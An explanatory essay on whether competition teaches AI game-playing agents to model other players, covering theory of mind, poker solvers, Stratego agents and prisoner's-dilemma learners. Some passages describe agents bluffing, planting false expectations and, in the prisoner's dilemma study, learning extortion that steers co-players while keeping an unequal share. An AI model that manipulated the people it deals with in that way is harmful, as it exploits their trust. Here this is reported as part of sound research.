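# Does competition teach artificial agents to model other minds?

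## What is the claim, and what counts as modeling another agent?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals or knowledge and to use them to predict or influence what it does. The term dates from the 1970s, when philosophers and animal behavior researchers began to argue over whether chimpanzees have this ability. Artificial intelligence researchers now ask the same question about programs that play games. Such a program, called an agent, may learn to beat other players or to work with them. In either case, it could be estimating what those players want and know, or it could just be learning which moves succeed.

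The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, an old idea about primates, suggests that rivalry should favor modeling others. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes need the reasoning ability they show in the laboratory when their lives in the forest look so easy. His answer was that the hard problems come from other apes. A social primate gains both by keeping its group together and by outmaneuvering the others in it, so it has to work out what they are likely to do from ambiguous evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. Because its rivals belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in outwitting them spreads and raises the standard for everybody, a process Humphrey called a ratchet. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted the paper in 1988, with its forerunners and newer field studies, in the book that gave the hypothesis its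 name. The name has misled people. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, pointed out that the hypothesis covers friendship and reconciliation as much as deceit, and that good memory and quick learning can account for most of the behavior in question without any representation of another's mind.

Testing this on animals has proved hard because nobody has a good measure of intelligence that works across species, and social and technical skills are hard to separate. Humphrey had already asked, in a postscript, for a laboratory test in which the subject must keep adjusting to a partner whose behavior depends partly on the subject's own. He suggested that the partner might be a computer-driven "social robot". With trained agents, both the subject and the partner can be programs. The experimenter can choose what earns points, rerun the training from the start with only that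 changed, and inspect what formed inside the agents afterwards.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues made the connection explicit in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a Go board to surround territory. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Each player's improvement creates a new problem for the other, much as in Humphrey's ratchet, but through training instead of evolution.

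### Two claims in one

"Competition teaches agents to model other minds" can mean that training an agent against opponents for long enough will produce estimates of their goals or beliefs inside it. It can also mean that competition produces such estimates more than cooperation does. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that teammates form estimates of each other just as good as the ones rivals form. Then competition is enough, but so is cooperation, and the estimates come from having to deal with other agents at all. Or suppose that competition produces the estimates in one training run out of five, and teamwork in one out of twenty. Then competition works better than teamwork, but a designer who relied on it would still fail to get the estimates most of the time.

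The two claims also need different evidence. An agent that beats strong players and turns out to track their intentions supports the claim that competition is enough. The comparison with cooperation also requires training a second agent, for a shared reward, on a game that otherwise matches the first. The games are hard to match because competitive games often hide more information, and rivals that learn keep changing their behavior.

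Either competition or cooperation could be argued to give agents more reason to model each other. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) describe the case for competition in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*: better social cognition would let an individual predict and control others while making it harder for them to predict it, so each side's improvement makes the other's earlier predictions less reliable. Teammates benefit from being predictable, and a fixed convention between them may make modeling unnecessary. But some cooperative games penalize an agent that ignores its partner. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the value of a hint depends on how the receiver interprets it.

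Modeling somebody badly can also be worse than not modeling them at all, which complicates both arguments. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, work this out for a coordinator that acts on guesses about its teammates. Let *a* be the share of guesses that are right. Count the gain from acting on a right guess as 1 and the result of acting on a wrong one as *ℓ*, which is negative if mistakes do harm. Acting on the guesses then earns

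*a* + (1 − *a*)*ℓ*,

compared with zero for ignoring the teammates, and the break-even point is *a* = |*ℓ*| / (1 + |*ℓ*|). If a mistake costs as much as a right guess gains, the coordinator must be right half the time to break even. If it costs three times as much, the bar is three quarters. The same arithmetic should hold for a rival, and there it cuts both ways: an opponent that disguises its plans makes a correct guess more valuable and also makes correct guesses rarer. So it is not obvious that a training process that rewards only results will favor modeling more when the other player is hostile.

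### How an agent learns a game

Most of the game-playing agents in this debate use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that uses what the agent has observed to assign a probability to each possible action.

In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. It produces long lists of numbers, called internal activations, as it turns an observation into an action. An agent that needs a memory commonly carries one such list, its hidden state, from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. If an opponent slipped behind a wall ten steps ago, only the hidden state can hold a trace of that. "Hidden" here means internal. The term is unrelated to hidden information, which is the cards, roles or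 private goals that one player knows and another does not. Agents are usually not rewarded directly for modeling other players' minds, so if an estimate of an opponent's plans does form in the hidden state, it is probably because it helped the agent earn reward.

The opponents often come from self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play is attractive, Leibo and colleagues explain, because it provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win and so would never learn what winning takes. But an agent can forget how to beat its older versions, so designers usually keep a large and varied pool of them. In games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to some other, training may cycle through the same strategies without making progress. And because the pool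 contains only past versions of the agent, the agent can do very well in it without ever facing a player who thinks differently.

Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rewards of two players. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 0. In a common-payoff game, which is fully cooperative, *r*₁ = *r*₂. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. In team sports, the two teams play a zero-sum game while the members of each team share a payoff, so an agent trained on a team sport practices both competition and cooperation.

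Humphrey's primates live in mixed-motive groups. He compared their dealings to chess, but added that chess lacks the sympathy that tempers a social animal's selfishness. So an experiment on zero-sum games alone would test a narrower idea than his, and perhaps a less promising one. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that as agents become more skilled at two-player zero-sum games, fewer strategies are worth playing and the agents stop encountering anything new. At an equilibrium of such a game, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, an agent may not need to model its opponent at all.

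### A seeker and a hider

Opponent modeling means estimating how a particular other agent behaves, what it wants or what it knows. When the other agent is a teammate, this is called partner modeling. Both terms cover methods ranging from simple counting to something like mind-reading, and a small game can illustrate the range. A hider chooses between a shed and a wood. A seeker gains a point for choosing the same place and loses a point for choosing the other. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models on almost exactly this game, in matches of 50 rounds. The seeker could play in at least five ways, each more demanding than the last.

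1. It reacts to habits. The shed has paid off more often, so the seeker goes to the shed. It keeps a score for each of its own actions and has nothing that stands for the hider. Replace the hider with a weighted coin and the seeker would carry on as before.
2. It predicts the next action. From how often the hider has used the shed, or from what it tends to do after a narrow escape, the seeker puts the chance of the shed at 0.7. It then plays its best response, the choice that earns most against that forecast. Action prediction needs no opinion about why the hider does anything.
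3. It infers a goal or a hidden fact. The hider picked a route in private before the game began. The seeker knows which routes are possible and works out from glimpses which one the hider is following, so it can predict a turn that it has never seen this hider take. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has a version of this game with small wheeled robots that see only what their front cameras show.
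4. It tracks a belief that may be false. The hider wants the shed, and somebody locked the shed while the hider was looking the other way. A seeker that combines the hider's goal with the true state of the door predicts the wood. A seeker that keeps the hider's outdated belief apart from its own knowledge predicts the shed, and is right.
5. It reasons about what the hider believes about the seeker. The hider has watched the seeker go to the shed three times running, expects a fourth visit and will choose the wood, so the seeker goes to the wood. It might also plant the expectation, by setting off for the shed in full view and then doubling back. That would resemble what Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, call tactical deception, in which an animal misleads familiar companions by using an ordinary, honest act out of its usual context.

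Where theory of mind begins on this ladder is partly a judgment call. Inferring a goal satisfies the definition, but there is a good case for requiring an agent to represent false beliefs, because when another agent's beliefs match the facts, the facts are enough to predict what it will do. Labels also vary between studies. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare a learner that tracks only its own payoffs, a player that estimates the opponent's choices from its past ones, and a player that also anticipates how its own choices will influence the opponent. They credit the second with "first-order beliefs", although on the seeker's ladder it is only predicting actions.

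### How a simple agent passes for a clever one

Suppose the hider stays put after escaping and moves after being caught, while the seeker alternates between the shed and the wood regardless of what happens. If the seeker catches the hider at the shed, both move to the wood. If it misses the hider at the shed, the hider stays in the wood, where the seeker looks next. The seeker therefore succeeds in every round from the second on. It does not react even to the hider's habits, yet an onlooker could easily describe it as knowing that the hider expects it to return to the place where it last succeeded.

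Trained models show a milder form of the same thing. Xie and colleagues report that a language model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 out of a possible 50 points as seeker against opponents playing that kind of stay-or-move strategy. It averaged only 1.0 against an opponent that models how other players learn, and it lost to the language model GPT-5.4 with a score of −8.6. The first score alone would have been misleading. There are no matched results from before this training, so we can't tell how much the training added.

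A better score also does not imply better predictions. Sohail and colleagues had language models play a worker who chooses between working and shirking while a computer-run employer decides whether to inspect. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing, its average payoff per round rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were significantly less accurate than a coin toss.

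van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, make the general point with a door. Somebody who holds it open for a colleague may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may just always hold doors, and the colleague cannot see the difference. They also cite a program for Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, that learned statistical patterns from records of human play and performed about as well as a program with explicit theory of mind. The confusion can run the other way: if the best reply to the hider's false belief is another trip to the shed, the most sophisticated seeker makes the same trip as the creature of habit.

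### Three kinds of evidence

Wins against familiar opponents are therefore very weak evidence that an agent models them. The easiest way to improve the test is to change the opponent. Against a hider that always picks the shed, the alternating seeker is right only half the time, however long they play. A seeker that forecasts from recent play recovers after a few rounds. A seeker that handles a locked door correctly the first time it meets one is even harder to explain by habit alone. Behavior with unfamiliar opponents can thus rule out particular simple explanations and show how widely a skill generalizes. It does not reveal the mechanism, because a large enough set of habits will work against many new opponents, and unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

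Decoding looks for information about another agent in a network's internal activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a chosen variable from those activations. The experimenter records the seeker's hidden state over many games, along with something the seeker was never told, such as the hider's private route. The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the route from the hidden state on some of the games and scores it on the rest. The route counts as decodable if the probe recovers it more accurately than suitable baselines do. The choice of baseline matters because, if the hider is in plain view halfway along the route, a probe on the raw camera image would do just as well. A probe for the hider's beliefs needs data from moments when the hider is wrong about the door, since otherwise it may only be reading the door's actual state. A successful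 probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not whether the agent uses it.

An intervention can test whether the agent uses the representation. The experimenter alters the hidden state mid-game so that it encodes the route to the wood instead of the route to the shed, then watches where the seeker goes. If the seeker heads for the wood, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the representation causally affects the agent's choices in the expected way. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information somewhere the experimenter didn't change.

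A weaker intervention changes what the agent is told without changing its activations. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual beliefs at 54 decision points from recorded games, and its agreement with the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. So the model could use correct beliefs when given them. In a separate test on 24 recorded matches, it had to infer the beliefs from the history of play, and its reports had about twice the squared error of a constant guess.

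## Can an agent win without modeling its opponent?

The seeker can also toss a coin, an option missing from the ladder. If it goes to the shed on heads and the wood on tails, it matches the hider half the time whatever the hider does, so its average score is zero. That is a poor score against a hider that always chooses the shed, but no hider, however clever, can push the seeker's average below zero.

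Game theorists call this game matching pennies. If the seeker chooses the shed with probability *p*, it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average against a hider in the shed, and 1 − 2*p* against a hider in the wood. The worse of these is −|2*p* − 1|, which reaches its maximum of zero at *p* = 1/2. A hider can exploit any other *p*. For example, a seeker that picks the shed 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points a round to a hider that always picks the wood.

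John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number like this zero. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average payoff when the players use the randomized strategies *x* and *y*. His minimax theorem states that

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee itself even if the opponent knows *x* and responds as well as possible. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Both sides equal *v*, which is called the value of the game, and the strategies that achieve it form a Nash equilibrium. By playing its equilibrium strategy, the first player earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, without having observed anything about that opponent. The second player's equilibrium strategy likewise holds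 any first player to at most *v* on average.

Von Neumann thought of games as a matter of asking yourself "what is the other man going to think I mean to do" (quoted in *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). But his minimax theorem implies that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can ignore that question and still guarantee an expected payoff of at least the game's value.

### Bluffing with three cards

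In matching pennies, the seeker can't infer anything within a round because both players choose at once. Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved a small game in which a player's action can reveal which card they hold. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player antes 1 and draws a card, and the last card stays face down. The opener, who acts first, either bets 1 or checks (passes without betting). The other player, the responder, can answer a bet by calling (matching it) or by folding and losing the ante. If the opener checks, the responder may bet, and then the opener calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

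In equilibrium, the opener bets the Jack with some probability *a* between 0 and 1/3, bets the King with probability 3*a*, and always checks the Queen. Betting the Jack is a bluff, since the bet can win only if the responder folds. The responder always calls with the King, never with the Jack, and with the Queen one time in three. The opener loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

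Suppose the responder holds the Queen and the opener bets. The opener has the Jack or the King, and the two were equally likely before the bet. By Bayes' rule,

P(Jack | bet) = *a* / (*a* + 3*a*) = 1/4.

Compared with folding, calling wins the pot of 3 units against the Jack and loses 1 more unit against the King, so on average it gains 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. Calling and folding are equally good, so this calculation doesn't explain why the responder should call exactly a third of the time.

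The answer lies in the opener's payoffs. Suppose the responder calls with the Queen with probability *c*, and the opener considers bluffing with the Jack instead of checking and losing the ante. Half the time the responder has the King and calls, so the bluff costs an extra 1. The other half of the time the responder has the Queen: the bluff gains 2 if the responder folds and costs an extra 1 if the responder calls. On average the bluff gains

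½ × (−1) + ½ × [2(1 − *c*) − *c*] = (1 − 3*c*)/2,

which is zero at *c* = 1/3. The responder's calling rate is therefore the one that leaves the opener nothing to gain from bluffing more or less. It does not depend on how often this particular opener bluffs.

An opener might instead bet every Jack and every King. A responder holding the Queen would then face a Jack after half of the bets, so calling would earn 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = +1 on average. The equilibrium responder still calls with the Queen only a third of the time. If the opener otherwise plays correctly, this responder wins 1/18 of a unit per hand, the same as against a perfect opener. A responder that always called with the Queen would win 5/18.

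The equilibrium responder infers something about a hidden card. Anyone who works out the 1/4 is estimating a fact that the opener knows and they don't, which is the third rung of the seeker's ladder. But the responder doesn't model its particular opponent, because it assumes the opener's strategy instead of learning it. The estimate is correct only if the opener follows that strategy, and it would stay at 1/4 even after a thousand hands against an opener that bluffs every time.

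Some mistakes lose chips even if the other player doesn't notice them. An opener that always bets the Queen loses 1/9 per hand instead of 1/18, because a responder holding the King always calls and one holding the Jack always folds. This is probably much of the reason equilibrium programs beat people in larger games, where there are far more ways to go wrong.

### How a program finds an equilibrium

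Kuhn could solve three-card poker by hand. For larger games, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Two copies of a program play each other repeatedly and keep records at every information set, meaning everything a player can observe when making a decision, such as "I hold the Queen and the opener has bet".

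1. Both players begin by choosing evenly among their legal actions, so the opener bets half its Jacks and half its Kings.
2. The algorithm compares each action with the player's current mixture. For the responder's Queen, calling averages 0, folding earns −1, and the even mixture earns −1/2. The regret for not calling is therefore +1/2 and the regret for not folding is −1/2.
3. It weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this decision, here 1/6, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. This is what makes the regret counterfactual: it counts the decision as if the player had been trying to reach it.
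4. It adds the results, +1/12 and −1/12, to running totals. In the next round the player chooses each action in proportion to its positive total, or evenly if no total is positive. The Queen now always calls.
5. The process repeats. Once the Queen always calls, bluffing with the Jack loses money, so the opener's total for bluffing falls. When the opener bluffs less, calling becomes less attractive in turn.

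The two strategies can keep changing in response to each other like this for a long time, but their averages over all the rounds settle down. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below *ε*, their average strategies are within 2*ε* of an equilibrium. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The calculation uses no data about any opponent except the other copy.

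The guarantee covers only the game that the program has solved. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together to make a version of two-player Texas hold'em small enough for CFR. After two billion rounds, a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. But Moravčík and colleagues examined four later programs that relied on simplified versions of no-limit hold'em, and found that outside those versions an opponent could win at least four times as much from each program as from a player who folds every hand.

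### Beliefs about an assumed player

Chess programs look ahead from the current position and estimate how good each resulting position is. This does not work directly in poker, because the value of a position depends on which cards each player is likely to hold, which depends on how each of them would have played every possible hand. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called ReBeL that deals with this by treating the probabilities of each player's possible hands as part of the position.

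In their example, two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise, but only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces 156 probabilities, one for taking each of the three actions with each of the 52 cards. The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players know the announcement and the action, so they can use Bayes' rule to update the chance that the acting player holds each card. The public history together with these chances, 52 for each player, is called a public belief state. If all the players know each other's policies, this game is strategically identical to the ordinary version, in which players see their own cards. Nothing in the current state of the refereed game is secret, so a program can search it.

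During training, ReBeL starts from the current public belief state and builds a tree of possible continuations a few moves deep. It runs CFR on the tree, with a neural network estimating the values at the tree's edge. The result becomes training data for the network. ReBeL then picks a belief state at the edge and repeats the process from there until the hand is over.

A public belief state includes the probabilities an observer should assign to ReBeL's own cards, as well as those ReBeL should assign to the opponent's. In that respect it reaches the fifth rung of the ladder, where the seeker reasons about what the hider believes about it. But it skips the second rung, because it contains no forecast based on how this opponent has been playing. All the probabilities are calculated on the assumption that everybody knows the players' policies.

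ReBeL has no access to a human opponent's policy, so it assumes one. Assuming that the human plays the policy the solver has just computed can leave ReBeL open to exploitation, as Brown and colleagues show with a version of rock-paper-scissors where the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If the solver's policy for the opponent is slightly off, with rock at 40.01% and paper at 39.99%, then always playing paper is a best response, and an opponent who knows this will play scissors every time. ReBeL instead picks one of the solver's rounds at random and assumes that everyone follows the policies from that round. Averaged over the random choice, its play is close to an equilibrium. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the strongest human specialists in two-player hold'em, by 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per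 hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths.

### What the champions left out

DeepStack, the earlier poker program that Moravčík and colleagues built, tracks even less about its opponent. Between decisions it keeps two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it holds each possible hand given how it has played so far. The other is the amount the opponent could expect to earn with each hand they might have. When DeepStack acts, it updates its range by Bayes' rule, because the action reveals something about its hand. When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither list. It considers hypothetical ranges for both players while looking ahead, but it never carries forward an estimate of the real opponent's hand. It still beat professionals by a statistically significant margin in a study of 44,000 hands.

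Libratus used information about its opponents to repair its own strategy, not to model and exploit them. It started from a blueprint, an approximate equilibrium computed in advance, and solved later parts of each hand in more detail as they came up. Brown and Sandholm (2018) report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it defeated four top specialists over 120,000 hands. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that one module identified the holes the humans had found in Libratus's play and moved its strategy closer to equilibrium there, which made it harder to exploit.

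Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, "plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt". When it looks ahead, it allows for some variety in how people play by letting each player continue in one of several prepared ways, but these are the same against every opponent. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked, Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals drawn from a pool of thirteen.

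This approach is much harder to apply to Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights another. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, but a Stratego player can choose among more than 10³³ arrangements, too many to list a probability for each. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent whose neural network chooses each move directly from the visible board, the recent moves and the public facts about each piece, without using beliefs or search.

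Self-play was hard to stabilize because ordinary learners tend to go in circles in matching pennies, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Perolat and colleagues changed the reward so that a player loses reward for straying from a reference policy and its opponent gains the same amount. Play then settles at a single point, which becomes the next reference, and repeating this procedure provably leads to an equilibrium. In their demonstration, the initial reference policy played heads 99.9% of the time, and the first round settled with one player at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. DeepNash uses a neural-network approximation of the procedure, and won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players online.

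DeepNash has no explicit opponent model, but its network might still have learned to encode estimates of hidden pieces in its activations. Neither its win rate nor the description of its design is enough to determine whether it did.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, reintroduced beliefs about hidden pieces with Ataraxos, which plays Stratego at a superhuman level. Ataraxos first learns to arrange and move its pieces through self-play, and the researchers then train a separate belief network on games that the finished agent plays against itself. The network receives the information available to one player and learns to predict the types of the other player's hidden pieces, which are recorded in the game data. Before each move in a real match, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from the belief network and plays candidate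 moves forward from them, choosing the moves for both sides as it would in self-play. It averages the estimated outcomes and adjusts its policy for that one decision. In its main test, it ran 1,000 such continuations, each 40 moves deep, in a little over a second.

Ataraxos therefore estimates its opponent's pieces as if it were playing itself. Sokota and colleagues point out that its search approximates self-play values whatever policy the real opponent has. However, they added random disruption to the belief network's training to help it handle positions that humans reach but Ataraxos doesn't. In another test, they replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones during training. Progress leveled off, partly because the agent learned bad assumptions about its opponents' pieces.

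Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, so he could use the games to look for weaknesses, but he won only one, drew four and lost 15. Twenty games are too few to rule out an exploitable weakness, and the game is too large to compute a best response and check. But the results do show that an agent can beat one of the best players in the world without learning anything about him in particular.

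The belief network is also weak evidence that competition teaches an agent to infer hidden facts, because the researchers built it into the agent and trained it directly on the right answers. The same design set records in Hanabi, where all the players are teammates, and beat the previous best programs in *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players team up against a third. The common feature of these games is a large amount of hidden information.

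### Where the guarantee stops

The minimax theorem requires two players with opposed interests. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) showed that every finite game has an equilibrium, regardless of the number of players or how their interests relate. But outside two-player zero-sum games, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player anything against the others. In some equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the player who acts second can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without losing anything or breaking the equilibrium. The other two can therefore both play correctly and still not know what they will earn.

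When a game has several equilibria, an agent also has to choose which one to play. Facebook AI's announcement of Pluribus gives the example of players on a ring who want to be as far from each other as possible. They can space themselves equally in infinitely many ways, each of which is an equilibrium, but if each player works out a different one, they will probably not end up equally spaced. Bargaining poses a similar problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each demand a share of ten coins and get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Seven for the buyer and three for the seller is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If each side plays the equilibrium that favors it, both demand seven and get nothing.

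Here an agent does need to know something about the others, if only which convention they follow. That is one reason agents trained purely by self-play can fare badly among humans in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. It also counts against the simplest version of the idea that rivalry favors modeling, because a two-player zero-sum game is where an agent can most safely ignore whom it is playing. Adding players does not always change this in practice, since Pluribus won despite having no theoretical guarantee.

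The guarantee is also only a minimum. Against weak players, an equilibrium strategy can win much less than the maximum possible, as it does against the opener that bluffs with every Jack. Trying to win more carries a risk, which is easy to calculate in Kuhn's game. The table gives the responder's average winnings per hand for three ways of playing the Queen against a bet, with everything else as in equilibrium.

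| How often the Queen calls | Against an opener that bluffs every Jack | Against the opener's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (equilibrium) | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| 2/3 | 3/18 | 0 |
| Always | 5/18 | −1/18 |

The best response to a responder that calls too often is to stop bluffing and bet only the King. Always calling therefore gains 4/18 if the opener bluffs every Jack and gives up 2/18 if the opener has stopped bluffing. It comes out ahead on average if the responder is more than one-third sure that it faces the bluffer. Beaumaster and Schrater derived the same break-even rule for teammates, and here a wrong guess loses half as much as a right guess gains. A responder can also call more often without always calling. The middle row shows that it could double its calling rate and still break even at worst.

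Even becoming one-third sure can take many hands, because evidence in poker accumulates slowly. When the responder folds, it never sees the opener's card. Luck also hides differences in skill. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that a player who is better by a hundredth of a small bet per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Brown and Sandholm gave slow learning as one reason for keeping Pluribus's strategy fixed, since the known methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. To win more than the equilibrium player, the responder has to learn during the match which row of the table it can safely use, and the opener can change its play as soon as the responder has learned this.

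## Do trained agents adapt to the particular opponent they face?

To win more than the equilibrium amount in Kuhn's poker, a responder has to find out during play what kind of opener it faces. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do something similar in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

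Defecting earns more points in any single round, but matches in this experiment lasted 100 rounds, so the best strategy depends on the other player. Against someone who always cooperates, constant defection earns 200 points and constant cooperation earns 100. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant cooperation still earns 100 but constant defection earns only 2. An agent that can't tell these two opponents apart will miss out on a lot of points against one of them.

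### Training against a varied pool

Each learning agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a simple random program. The program had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent's only information about which kind of co-player it faced was the history of the current match.

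Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the second, a network learned to predict the whole course of a match, including both players' moves and rewards. It first learned from 200,000 matches between random programs, which gave this method a head start. Before each move, the agent used the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and made the action with the better simulated results more likely. The network then retrained on the matches the agent had played.

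With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of effects, which they reproduced one at a time:

1. An agent that trained only against the random programs learned to adapt. During a match, it picked up how its co-player behaved and settled on the best response.
2. The researchers froze that agent, so that its network no longer changed, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: it steered the frozen agent into cooperating while keeping more than an equal share of the points for itself.
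3. Two extorters then trained against each other. Each one's attempts to steer the other made both more cooperative, first within matches and then, as training continued, from the start.

The last step was less reliable with the standard algorithm, under which some pairs of extorters later returned to mutual defection. The second step also shows a drawback of adapting, since an agent that changes its play in response to its co-player lets the co-player influence it.

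Weis and colleagues then ran two ablations, removing parts of the setup to see which ones mattered. In one, they told each agent at the start of a match whom it was playing, giving it either the program's five probabilities or a blank code that stood for a learning agent. In the other, they removed the random programs, so that each agent played only against one other learner. In both ablations, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.

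Playing for its own reward against a single co-player was therefore not enough to make an agent cooperate, and Weis and colleagues argue that it was not enough to make the agent learn to identify co-players either. The ablations support the second conclusion less directly. Defection is the right reply to someone who always defects, so two agents could defect against each other even if each had a perfect model of the other. The agents that knew whom they were playing defected too. Weis and colleagues attribute this to their having no need to learn during the match, which left the other player no learning to influence. When the researchers removed the random programs, they also changed the predictive agents' head start, replacing matches between programs with random sequences of moves. But agents trained with the standard algorithm, which had no head start, also collapsed into defection.

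The test against fixed programs is better evidence that the agents adapt to individuals, but it is weak evidence that competition teaches them to do so. The random programs don't learn or pursue anything. The agent learned to identify its co-player because the programs were all different, and training with a varied pool of teammates could presumably have the same effect. A program with five probabilities also has no goal or belief, so the agent had only behavior to identify. This puts its skill on the second rung of the seeker's ladder, action prediction. Extortion requires something more, because the extorter's success depends on how its own moves change the other player's.

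### Building the model in

Many designers have preferred to give their agents an explicit opponent model, a separate part of the system that learns to predict something about the other player. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Boyd-Graber, 2016) took this approach. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as one of the works that model outward actions and leave mental states aside. Other designers have worked with agents that see only part of the game. For example, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) used a network with memory to summarize the opponent as a list of numbers, called an embedding (cited in Petran and Edelkamp, *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, 2027).

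Oguntola and colleagues did not want to rely on reward alone to teach agents to model other minds, since agents can play well by following simpler rules. They trained agents on beliefs first, to see whether this improved their play.

Their game has two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two teammates earn more the closer they get to the target and the farther their adversary stays from it. The teammates can work out which landmark it is from a distance signal, but the adversary has to infer it from how they move. Each agent's network contains a layer that states its beliefs about the target, and the researchers train this layer on the correct answers. In some versions the network also predicts what every other agent believes, and the agent's reward becomes

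*r* = *r*(task) + *λ* · *r*(ToM),

where *r*(ToM) is minus the average error of these predictions and *λ* sets how much they count. An agent can raise this bonus by predicting better, but also by moving to where it can watch the others, or by acting so that their beliefs become easier to predict.

With the bonus, the teammates' average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76. When only the adversary received it, its average reward improved from −15.17 to −14.01. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results come from one simple game and five training runs per version. No version had a bonus for predicting something other than beliefs, so any extra prediction task of similar difficulty might have helped.

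### Foraging in fog

Petran and Edelkamp asked when an opponent model is worth having. In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid. An agent can see up to two cells away in thick fog and five in thin fog, but not through walls. The first agent to reach a piece of food gets 1 point, and they split the point if they arrive together. One map has five pieces of food close together in the center, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Because the maps are symmetric, the value of the game to each player is half the food, which is 2.5 points on the first map and 3.5 on the second.

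An agent here most needs to know where its rival is heading. Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes the current observation and up to 50 past ones, and outputs a map showing the probability that each cell is the rival's destination. To label the training data, the researchers check after each game which food the rival reached and mark that cell as its goal for the moves leading up to it. The agent's main network, which estimates how much reward each move will bring, receives the map as an extra input, laid over the walls and the food. The plain agent used for comparison has the same main network without this input.

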